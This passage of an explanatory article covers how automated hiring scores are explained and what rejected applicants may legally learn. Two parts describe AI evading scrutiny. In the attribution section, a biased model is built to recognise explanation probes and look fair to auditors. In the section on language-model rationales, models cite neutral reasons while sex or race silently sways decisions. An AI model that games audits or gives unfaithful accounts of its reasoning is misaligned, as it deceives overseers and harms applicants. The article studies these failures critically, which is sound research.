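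However, an explanation can accurately describe how a score was calculated even if the score is a poor guide to who will do the job well. The formula shows that a year of experience counts for as much as eight marks on the test, but not whether experienced people do the job better.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the applicant's data would have changed the result. A certificate would have raised this applicant's score to 65, two more years of experience to 63, and ten more marks to exactly 60. One more year and two more marks would also have been enough. All of these explanations are true, so an employer that gives only one has to choose. The choice matters to the applicant, who may be able to get a certificate much sooner than two years' experience. The employer can also pick the explanation least likely to cause a dispute.

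Software often picks the smallest change in the data that would alter the result, but size is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the smallest change may differ from person to person. An applicant who was ill on the day of a test may easily gain ten marks by retaking it, while the same gain may be out of reach for someone who was well.

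### The comparison behind a reason

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that raised or lowered it. It needs a reference, because three years' experience is only "low" compared with something else. For a formula that just adds up weighted inputs, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the contribution of each input relative to the average:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

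The same calculation works with any other reference. Suppose the average applicant has five years' experience and a mark of 60, and half of all applicants are certified. The average score is then 75. Another applicant, with four years' experience, no certificate and a mark of 48, scores exactly 60. The table compares the rejected applicant with both.

| Input | Points below the average applicant | Points below the applicant at the cut-off | Change that would be enough on its own |
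|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 | 4 | Two more years |
| Certificate | 5 | 0 | Getting one |
| Test mark | 7 | 1 | Ten more marks |
| Total | 20 | 5 | |

The test accounts for 35% of the shortfall in the first comparison and 20% in the second, where the certificate accounts for none. The explanation also depends on which applicant at the cut-off is used for comparison. Someone with three years' experience, a certificate and a test mark of 36 also scores 60. Compared with that person, the rejected applicant did better on the test and lost points only for the missing certificate.

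US lenders face the same choice when they refuse credit. They must give the main reasons, which they usually take from a standard list of reason codes, such as short length of employment. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule that requires this, allows lenders to identify the reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

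If the employer in the example gave its two largest reasons, they would be experience and the test, whichever comparison in the table it used. It would leave out the certificate, although adding only a certificate would have got the applicant through. The applicant also cannot tell from a code such as "insufficient experience" whether they were one year short or ten.

### Shapley values

Dividing up a score is harder when one input's effect depends on another. Suppose the employer now gives the 10 points for a certificate only to applicants with at least four years' experience. The rejected applicant has neither the certificate nor the four years, and the reference applicant has both. It is then unclear which missing qualification accounts for the loss of those 10 points.

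One way to find out is to start with the reference applicant and replace one input at a time. Removing the certificate first loses all 10 points, and reducing the experience afterwards loses no more of them. In the other order, experience takes all the blame. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the gains from cooperation in games, average the result over every possible order:

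contribution of an input = average over all orders of (score after adding the input − score before adding it)

Here each input gets 5 of the 10 points. Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, but 20 can be ordered in more than two quintillion, so software usually relies on shortcuts or estimates. SHAP is a widely used set of tools for this.

An equal split is a reasonable way to assign the points, but it does not predict what the applicant would gain from a change. The explanation attributes 5 points to the missing certificate, yet getting the certificate would add nothing to the score while the applicant has only three years' experience. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that most attributions do not show what would happen if someone changed an input.

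### Methods and models that disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method relies on assumptions, so a list of reasons means little unless those assumptions are stated with it.

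One such assumption concerns how to treat an input as unknown. SHAP can replace the input with values from other applicants, but this may create impossible combinations, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years' experience. Another method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of an application and has the software score them. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

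*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that a biased model can be built so that its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. The model detects the artificial applications used to produce the explanations and scores them fairly, but still discriminates against real applicants. A regulator that saw only the explanations would miss the discrimination.

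The reasons can also depend on which model the employer bought. Thackshanaramana compared models that made the same predictions across 24 datasets. In 35% of the comparisons, the correlation between the models' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as those built from decision trees and those that add up weighted inputs. An employer that replaced its software could therefore reject the same people but give many of them different reasons.

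Explanations can also agree. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 models that predicted wine quality and found the same most important input for all of them. The paper interprets this as the models really sharing a main reason. But it also found that LIME tends to pick the same dominant input for different models where SHAP shows differences, so agreement between explanations does not prove them right.

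### Stand-ins for race and sex

Suppose half of the applicants in the worked example are women, the women average four years' experience and the men six, and their certificates and marks do not differ on average. The formula does not use sex, so an explanation that describes only the formula attributes all 8 points that a woman loses for having less experience to experience, and none to sex.

Another version of Shapley values accounts for correlations between the inputs in the data. If sex comes first in the order, being a woman lowers the applicant's expected score by 4 points, and her three years' experience lowers it by 4 more. If experience comes first, it lowers the expected score by 8 points, and being a woman doesn't change it further. Averaged over the two orders, 6 points of the reduction are attributed to experience and 2 to sex.

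Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. The first explanation shows that the formula ignores sex, but does not show that the weight on experience puts women at a disadvantage. The second shows the disadvantage, but could make a reader wrongly think that the software used sex. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. ProPublica built an approximate model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race.

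Reason codes reveal even less about stand-ins because they group inputs under general labels. The hiring tool that Amazon abandoned had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). A code such as "extracurricular activities" would have hidden this penalty, which an explanation listing individual words would have shown.

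AI scores can favour applicants of a particular ethnicity or gender even when CVs have no names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 artificial CVs for jobs in Singapore, leaving the qualifications unchanged. Across 18 language models, the results favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified ethnicity from these details almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed the languages. An employer could truthfully give "additional skills" as a reason for a score without noticing that the languages had signalled ethnicity.

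Researchers can look for stand-ins directly. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes an attribution method applied to GPT-4.1-nano as it picked IT workers' CVs from a collection covering several occupations. The explanations included each person's race, gender and political orientation, which the model had not received, and these had a negligible effect. That is mildly reassuring, but telling IT workers from chefs and teachers is easy and leaves little room for bias. Choosing among similar IT workers would be a harder test.

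Researchers can also test whether explanation methods find stand-ins. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, includes artificial CVs in which gender affects the result only through factors such as education and work experience. Because these connections were chosen in advance, researchers know what a correct explanation should show.

### Unstable scores and moving cut-offs

An explanation assumes that the same applicant would get the same score again. Privacy International found that identical CVs did not always get the same score. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested CV rewrites that left the candidate's competence unchanged. These reversed a large fraction of decisions, even with the models best at recognising competence. If the stated reason for such a model's decision is "limited leadership experience", the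 applicant may have had enough experience but described it in the wrong words.

The explanation for a result can also depend on whether the model is asked for a score or a yes-or-no decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the model MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average fell to 59.5, just below the cut-off in the worked example, so the missing qualifications would explain a rejection by score. But when they asked the same model for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time.

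The same paper found no significant overall link between surnames and scores, but some individual results differed sharply. Two versions of a CV with different surnames both scored 85. After the researchers removed the same two qualifications from each, one scored 55 and the other 78. "Missing qualifications" would be a plausible reason for rejecting the version that scored 55, but it cannot explain the 23-point difference.

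Even if the score is stable, a change that would be enough this year may not be enough next year if the cut-off depends on the other applicants. Suppose the employer takes the 100 highest scorers, and the hundredth scores 60 this year. If the hundredth scores 64 next year, the rejected applicant would still fail with ten more marks or two more years, and would pass only with the certificate. If the hundredth scores 66, none of the three changes would be enough on its own.

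Applicants who follow the same advice also compete with each other. If 80 rejected applicants get the certificate and score above 60 next year, and 100 new applicants also score above 60, 80 of the 180 will still be rejected. An employer can truthfully say what would have been enough in the last round, but can't promise that it will be enough in the next.

If the software compares applicants directly, even someone with no chance of the job can affect the result. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two applicants with different strengths, then added a third who was worse than the first in every respect but worse than the second in only one. This made both models more likely to choose the first applicant, although for GPT-4 the effect was not significant in one of the six jobs. Those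 models are now old, but the problem for explanations is general. An applicant might lose because of who else applied, and a list of their own weaknesses would not show that.

### Rationales written by language models

A language model can write a fluent rationale for its score in seconds. The rationale is more text generated by the model, not a record of how it calculated the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls a rationale incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not.

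In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5 choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and left everything else unchanged, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills, character or age, and never sex.

Later models have shown smaller effects of the same kind. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of a CV with a job description. The models had to reason in writing before deciding whether to offer an interview. The researchers changed details that signalled sex or race, such as names and pronouns, and checked whether the written reasoning cited these when the decision changed. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of those cases.

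In five of the seven models, signs that the applicant was a woman raised the chance of an interview, usually without any mention in the model's reasoning. Names or affiliations associated with Black applicants did the same in five models. The differences were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers tested only one software engineering job. Other language models generated the changes to the CVs, so some may have altered more than sex or race.

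Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found differences of up to 12% in interview rates after adding realistic details such as a company's name and culture. The models again favoured women and Black applicants. The name of a college was enough to affect the results, for example when a CV mentioned Morehouse, a historically Black college, instead of Emory. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications for the decisions.

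These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current software may behave differently. The direction of the differences also varies between studies, since the models in the Singapore experiment favoured some groups of men. Reading one rationale could not reveal any of these influences. The researchers found the differences by changing the applications and running the models again.

There is also evidence that rationales are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on seven sets of data, including one about which employees were likely to leave. Other models had to predict what each model would decide in a similar case, with or without reading its explanation of the first decision. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

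gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, for example, the gain is 20% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had reached the same answer. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every model using them made the wrong prediction.

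The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. If an applicant's sex changes four decisions in 100, a rationale that never mentions sex can still predict the other 96 correctly. A rationale may therefore be a good guide to what usually matters to the model without reliably showing whether it discriminates. Mayne and colleagues did not find that sex or race made explanations especially misleading in their income data. Luo and colleagues found that the explanations of two small models made predictions worse on quiz questions where a planted hint had changed the answer.

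Some rationales are wrong about the text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to answer quiz questions and state what information was missing from an option they had rejected. In about 32% of the cases where they named something specific, the option did contain that information. The "candidates" were quiz answers, not job applicants, so the rate may not carry over to hiring. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by checking the CV, but has no claim to check when a rationale omits something that influenced the score.

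Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale before the score did not consistently reduce the differences between groups, and sometimes increased them. A rationale that mentions race is not necessarily better. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast's rationales mentioned race and sex far more often than those of the other models, but in loan decisions they sometimes added that these were irrelevant. Such a denial would need testing like any other reason.

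Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes every fact the explanation does not give as a reason, and the first model then decides again without seeing the original question. In the nurse example, this would remove the nurses' sex. On the quiz questions with hints, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations mentioned rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. The method would be harder to apply to a CV, where one detail can convey two facts. If the explanation cites an applicant's leadership as captain of a women's hockey team, the second model might keep that detail, which also reveals the applicant's sex.

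### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should make decisions with serious consequences using models that are readable from the start, such as short lists of rules or formulas with a few whole-number weights. Rudin says they should stop trying to explain "black boxes", models that are too complicated or secret to understand. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, but when an explanation is right only 90% of the time, nobody knows which cases it gets wrong.

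Rudin considers it a myth that complicated models are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, though greater accuracy is the usual argument for using them. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. One of the rules treats young men differently from young women. Because the model is readable, anyone can see that rule and object to it, though being readable does not make the model fair.

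Short models are also less prone to input errors. If each factor has a 1% chance of a typing error, more than half of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one. With the three inputs in the worked example, only about 3% will. A reviewer can also adjust a readable score for facts that the software lacks. If the applicant has two years of unpaid experience that the form did not record, the reviewer can add 8 points and see that the score should have been 63.

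Vendors have a commercial reason to resist, because they would find it hard to charge for each use of a formula that customers can copy. They may also say that applicants would game a published formula. Rudin answers that if a score measures the right things, people can raise it only by becoming better qualified. That argument works for the certificate but less well for a CV score that applicants can raise by adding keywords.

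A more serious objection is that hiring data are often not well organised. Rudin's examples come mainly from criminal justice, medicine and energy. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, but a CV is free text. Readable weights would also not help an applicant check a score based on online games. Nor does a readable formula remove proxy variables or stop other applicants from raising the cut-off.

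An employer could combine the two approaches by having a language model extract facts from each CV and using a readable formula to score them. Applicants and reviewers could then check both the facts and the calculation. The evidence on extraction is mixed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models reliably detected when researchers had added a preferred qualification to a CV, but their detection rates ranged from 26% to 87% when required qualifications had been removed. Showing applicants the extracted facts would correct few of these errors, because few people would complain that the software had credited them with a certificate they do not have.

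## What the law entitles a rejected applicant to know

An applicant can correct a misread CV or question a misleading explanation only if the employer discloses something about the score. Suppose the applicant in the worked example, who scored 55 when the cut-off was 60, receives a two-line rejection email. Depending on where they applied, the law may entitle them to be told that the employer uses software and how it works, and to be given reasons for the result, a copy of the data and a way to contest the rejection. Many applicants can claim only some of these, often because the rules apply only when no human was really involved in the decision.

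### Notice that the employer uses software

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, employers must tell applicants how they will use their personal data. Article 13 covers data that the applicant supplies, such as a CV, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a profile on a networking site. An employer that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must disclose that too.

The two articles are less clear about advisory scores. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took a broad view in 2026 when a company planned to use software to analyse, score and rank CVs. The company said that a human would always make the final decision, but the AEPD warned that it must tell applicants what part the tool plays in assessing them, according to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*. The warning was preventive, not a sanction, and it does not bind authorities in other countries.

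Since 5 October 2026, a Spanish decree has also required employers to tell most employees in writing if they use algorithmic decision systems. New employees must be told before they start work. Rejected applicants never become employees, so they still have to rely on the GDPR. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers across the EU to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

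In the United States, Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice if they use AI in recruitment or hiring, whether or not a human makes the decision. The statute's wording is notice to "an employee", but this presumably includes applicants, since a notice about recruitment would make little sense if they did not receive it. The statute leaves the timing and form to the state's Department of Human Rights. New York City requires notice ten business days in advance, but only for tools that meet its narrow definition.

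From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will require notice, mainly from larger companies. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the company uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, they analyse it alongside other relevant information, and they have the authority to change the decision. A manager who confirms a rejection in ten seconds would not meet that standard, so the employer would have to give notice.

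The ICO thought the applicants it considered would know about the software because the process made its use obvious. That is true of an online game or a chatbot interview, but harder to accept for CV scoring, where the applicant only uploads a file. Even an applicant who has just played a scored game cannot tell whether the score will lead to automatic rejection or only inform a recruiter's decision.

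### Information on how the software works

When an employer makes automated decisions, the GDPR also entitles applicants to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. The employer must provide this when it collects the data, and again if the applicant asks. The UK has kept these rules.

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* says employers should tell applicants how they use the tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. The explanation doesn't have to be complex, and employers can leave out details that would let applicants game the system.

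The ICO found no substantial evidence that employers gave applicants meaningful information about the logic behind the scores, and it saw no information about accuracy. Some employers sent applicants to the vendor's privacy policy. The ICO criticised this because it suggests that the vendor is accountable for the decision, and because applicants cannot learn from a vendor's policy how a particular employer uses the score.

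One employer in the ICO's case studies used software to score CVs and written applications against a job profile, and then ranked applicants by their scores. Its privacy policy listed applicants' rights, including the right to contest an automated decision, but described the screening only as something that "may be automated". Applicants could not learn from the policy which tool the employer used, how it worked, or whether it made the decision, so they could not tell whether there was an automated decision to contest.

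Another employer used online games to decide automatically whom to interview. Its notice was better, since it disclosed the automated decisions and linked to a form for requesting human review. But the notice did not explain the logic behind the decisions, and few applicants would find it because the employer never pointed them to it during the hiring process.

A statement about accuracy could also mislead a rejected applicant. An employer that calls its tool "95% accurate" might mean that the software extracts qualifications correctly from 95% of CVs, or that 95% of its recommendations match a recruiter's. Neither figure measures how often the software rejects suitable people.

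Since 2020, Illinois has had a separate rule for recorded video interviews. Before the interview, an employer that uses AI to analyse the recording must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and must get the applicant's consent. Applicants can decline, but they may lose the chance of the job. California's notice will also have to explain how the software works, but companies may leave out trade secrets.

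### Reasons for the result

General information about a tool would not explain why the applicant scored 55. The leading EU judgment on what an explanation of a single result must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Like the same court's SCHUFA judgment, it concerned credit, but its reasoning extends to other automated decisions covered by Article 22.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and said that trade secrets protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this explanation was not enough.

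CK still got no more information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied. When she challenged this, another court appointed an expert, who said that she needed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. That court also noticed that the information the agency had given CK showed she had very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit.

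The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand either. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. A company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complex. The agency also had to explain why the result that led to the refusal differed from the one it had shown CK.

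The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The employer could tell the applicant who scored 55 that a certificate, two more years of experience or ten more marks would have been enough. The judgment leaves open whether the employer must give all three or may choose one.

Employers that have a language model write their rejection reasons could have trouble with the words "actually applied". A fluent rationale may leave out something that affected the score, and then it does not describe the procedure the software applied. Counterfactuals are easier to test because the employer can change the data and run the software again. But if identical CVs receive different scores, as they did on Talenteria, the employer cannot promise that ten more marks would have led to a pass.

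The judgment also limits what companies can keep secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance with such a rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An employer therefore cannot withhold all explanation by citing its vendor's trade secrets.

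The same procedure applies to data about other people. CK's expert recommended showing her a list of scores calculated over a year under the same rule, so she could check whether the agency had told her the truth. In hiring, an applicant ranked 501st would need to know something about the applicants above them to check the rank. Under the judgment, a regulator or court could examine those applicants' data without necessarily disclosing it to the rejected applicant.

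This protection is slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to Vienna. An applicant who waited that long would have found another job or left the field. The judgment is more likely to help applicants by changing what employers routinely disclose than by supporting individual lawsuits.

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only automated decisions. Under SCHUFA, an employer that draws strongly on a score probably makes an automated decision even if a manager confirms the result. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result for people already in work. It ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, after finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. But if a manager really considers an application and gives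 the score some weight, the GDPR does not clearly entitle the applicant to an explanation of the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that relies on the output of a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains, the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. The deployer, which in hiring is the employer, must provide the explanation. The vendor must give the employer the information it needs but does not have to answer applicants.

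The employer must explain the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could meet the first requirement by telling an applicant that the software ranked them 4,200th out of 10,000 and that the recruiter read only the top 500. That would tell the applicant far more than most rejection emails do, but not why they ranked 4,200th. It is unsettled whether the "main elements of the decision" include the inputs that lowered the score. They probably should if the human review was only nominal, because the score is then the only real element of the decision.

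The start date is also uncertain. Agent Liability EU gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original timetable. According to Legal 500, the July amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it was not postponed, and applicants have had the right since August. But the rule that makes recruitment tools high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so employers can argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027. This seems the better reading, because Article 86 depends on that classification.

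Even then, some applicants may not get the right, because the Act exempts older tools whose design does not change significantly. Two employers could reject the same person on the same day using similar software, and only the employer with the newer product might owe an explanation.

### Reasons under UK and US law

In the UK, Article 22C requires employers who make significant automated decisions to give applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The provisions have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

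Employers must provide information about a decision without waiting for a request. The ICO says this information must be more specific to the person than a privacy notice, and should give them what they need to decide whether to ask for a review. Many employers thought their privacy notice was enough. An applicant rejected with a score of 55 could still be owed an explanation of their own rejection, even if they had already received an adequate privacy notice.

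The ICO has not yet settled how detailed this account must be. It consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO had indicated the final version would appear in the summer, but by July the ICO's own list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gave "Winter 2026". In late November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027.

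US federal law has no general rule that employers must explain a rejection, although lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. Colorado will come closest to such a rule for hiring. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had never taken effect and would have regulated "high-risk" systems much as the EU does. The new law, SB 26-189, focuses on what companies tell people and applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

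After an adverse outcome, a Colorado employer will have 30 days to describe the decision in plain language, explain the technology's role and tell the applicant how to request technical details, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. An adverse outcome includes a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity, which seems to cover a rejection before the interview. A score that left the application unread would seem to have materially influenced that rejection, even if a manager clicked the button to reject the applicant.

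The law is due to cover decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the state attorney general completing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine says a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay the law.

California's privacy rules instead require the applicant to ask. From the same day, someone subject to an automated decision can request information about the software's logic and how the company used the output to reach the result. The company can again withhold trade secrets. Unlike the CJEU, the rules do not require it to submit them to a regulator or court first, so a vendor's secret formula is probably better protected in California than in Austria.

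California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, do not require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. They confirm that discrimination law covers automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. An applicant can benefit from those records only after suing or complaining to the state.

### A copy of the data and the score

A request for data can reveal things that an explanation leaves out. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. This right applies whether software or a human made the decision. The CJEU treated the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet had generated as data CK could request, and the same reasoning should cover a hiring score.

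Suppose the applicant who scored 55 asks for a copy of their data. It shows three years' experience, no certificate, a test mark of 46 and the score. If the applicant does hold the certificate, they can see the mistake without understanding the formula. An explanation that attributed the low score to "limited experience" might not have revealed the error. The CJEU drew a similar distinction, holding that people use the copy to check whether their data is accurate and the explanation to learn how the company used it.

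The copy can also help if the manager made notes on the application, since these are probably the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. If the only note on file is "low match score", the applicant has some evidence that the human review was nominal.

A copy of the data is less useful when they mean little to the applicant. Someone rejected on the basis of pymetrics games could obtain their measurements and their score of 0.43 but could not tell whether the score was right. The copy may also not show that nobody opened the application, because the GDPR entitles people to their personal data but not necessarily to the employer's full records of what its staff did.

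UK applicants have the same right. Californians can also request their data, including inferences drawn to build a profile of them, from companies that the state's privacy law covers. Most other American applicants have no comparable right, which helps explain why two of them have turned to a law about credit reports.

### Contesting the rejection

When the GDPR allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The CJEU said the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people use these rights, since they cannot effectively contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

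The ICO's case studies show how such a right can fail in practice. One employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and software to decide which of them would meet a human interviewer. It did better than most by emailing applicants about the decision and their right to human intervention, but it had no way of handling requests for it. In another example, an automatic rejection email did not say how to challenge the decision or supply more information.

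Employers told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely queried or contested decisions. The ICO could not explain why. Applicants may have accepted the results, thought a challenge would be pointless or not known they could make one. If an employer never mentioned the right to contest a decision, the lack of challenges is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied. The rarity of challenges does suggest that, for now, the earlier assumption that 2% would ask for a review (190 of 9,500 people) may be too high and that reviews on request correct few errors.

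An applicant may also discover an error too late to get the job. Suppose an employer holds interviews two weeks after the rejection but takes a month to answer the applicant's request for data. By the time the applicant can point out the missing certificate, the places are filled, and the GDPR does not require the employer to keep one open. The applicant may still get the record corrected before next year's round.

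American states differ on whether applicants can contest a decision. Colorado's new law also provides for human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. California will let people opt out of automated decisions. In hiring, however, an employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the software works as intended without unlawful discrimination. Most employers would say their tool meets these conditions. Neither the Illinois notice duty nor Article 86 of the AI Act includes a right to contest.

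### Kistler v. Eightfold and credit reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law from 1970, is unusual because it gives applicants information before the employer rejects them. It covers more than credit, and treats a background check by an outside company as a "consumer report". According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, an employer that uses such a report must disclose in a separate document that it will obtain one, get the applicant's written permission, and give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it.

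In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use to rank applicants. Kistler has almost 20 years' experience in product management but got no interviews for the senior PayPal roles she applied for through the platform, according to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*. Microsoft rejected Bhaumik two days after she applied. Both women say Eightfold secretly gave applicants a match score from 0 to 5 and employers often discarded low scorers before a human looked at their applications.

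The case depends on whether the match score is a consumer report. If it is, the same steps would apply to it, and Eightfold would need a procedure for applicants to dispute errors. The act applies when an employer rejects someone even partly because of a report, so having a manager confirm each rejection or read every application would not remove these duties if the score still played a part.

The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers information from social media, location data and online activity. Eightfold denies this, and its spokesperson said that it uses only what applicants provide or employers share (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). The product resembles a background check if the plaintiffs are right, but if Eightfold is right, it looks more like software that an employer uses to sort its own applications.

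National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) expects Eightfold to argue that it is not a reporting agency, because the definition covers only companies that assemble or evaluate information to supply consumer reports to others. Eightfold might also rely on an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person. The word "evaluate" in the definition helps the plaintiffs, because a company can evaluate information that it did not collect. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that hiring scores of this kind were probably consumer reports, but it later withdrew the guidance.

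A victory would entitle applicants to receive the report and dispute inaccurate information in it, but not to be given reasons. The applicant with the unrecorded certificate would have a good chance of getting the report corrected in time. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions the label "introvert" as an example from the case. Such a label would be harder to dispute, and a prediction of 2.5 out of 5 would be harder still to prove inaccurate. The act also lets reporting agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" from people who ask for their files, so applicants might see the score only in the employer's copy of the report.

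The risk of paying damages would probably still lead vendors to start sending disclosures long before a regulator made them do so. The plaintiffs seek between $100 and $1,000 for each federal violation and $10,000 for each violation of a similar California law. At the federal rates, one violation for each of the 9,500 low scorers in the earlier example would cost between $950,000 and $9.5 million for a single hiring round.

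Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California in March. On 1 October, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described it as a test of whether the act covers scoring tools. The court does not appear to have ruled on that question by early December. Even if the plaintiffs win, the act would not cover an employer that builds and runs its own scoring tool, because no outside company would supply a report.

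### Who gets reasons after a nominal review

Most enforcement so far has been outside hiring, in cases such as CK's and the Uber drivers'. California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in 2025, partly for not telling job applicants about their privacy rights, but that case did not concern automated decisions. The ICO did not name or penalise any of the employers it studied.

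On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Participating authorities will examine candidate screening tools, including the right of access to information about them. Participation is voluntary, so applicants in some countries may notice no difference.

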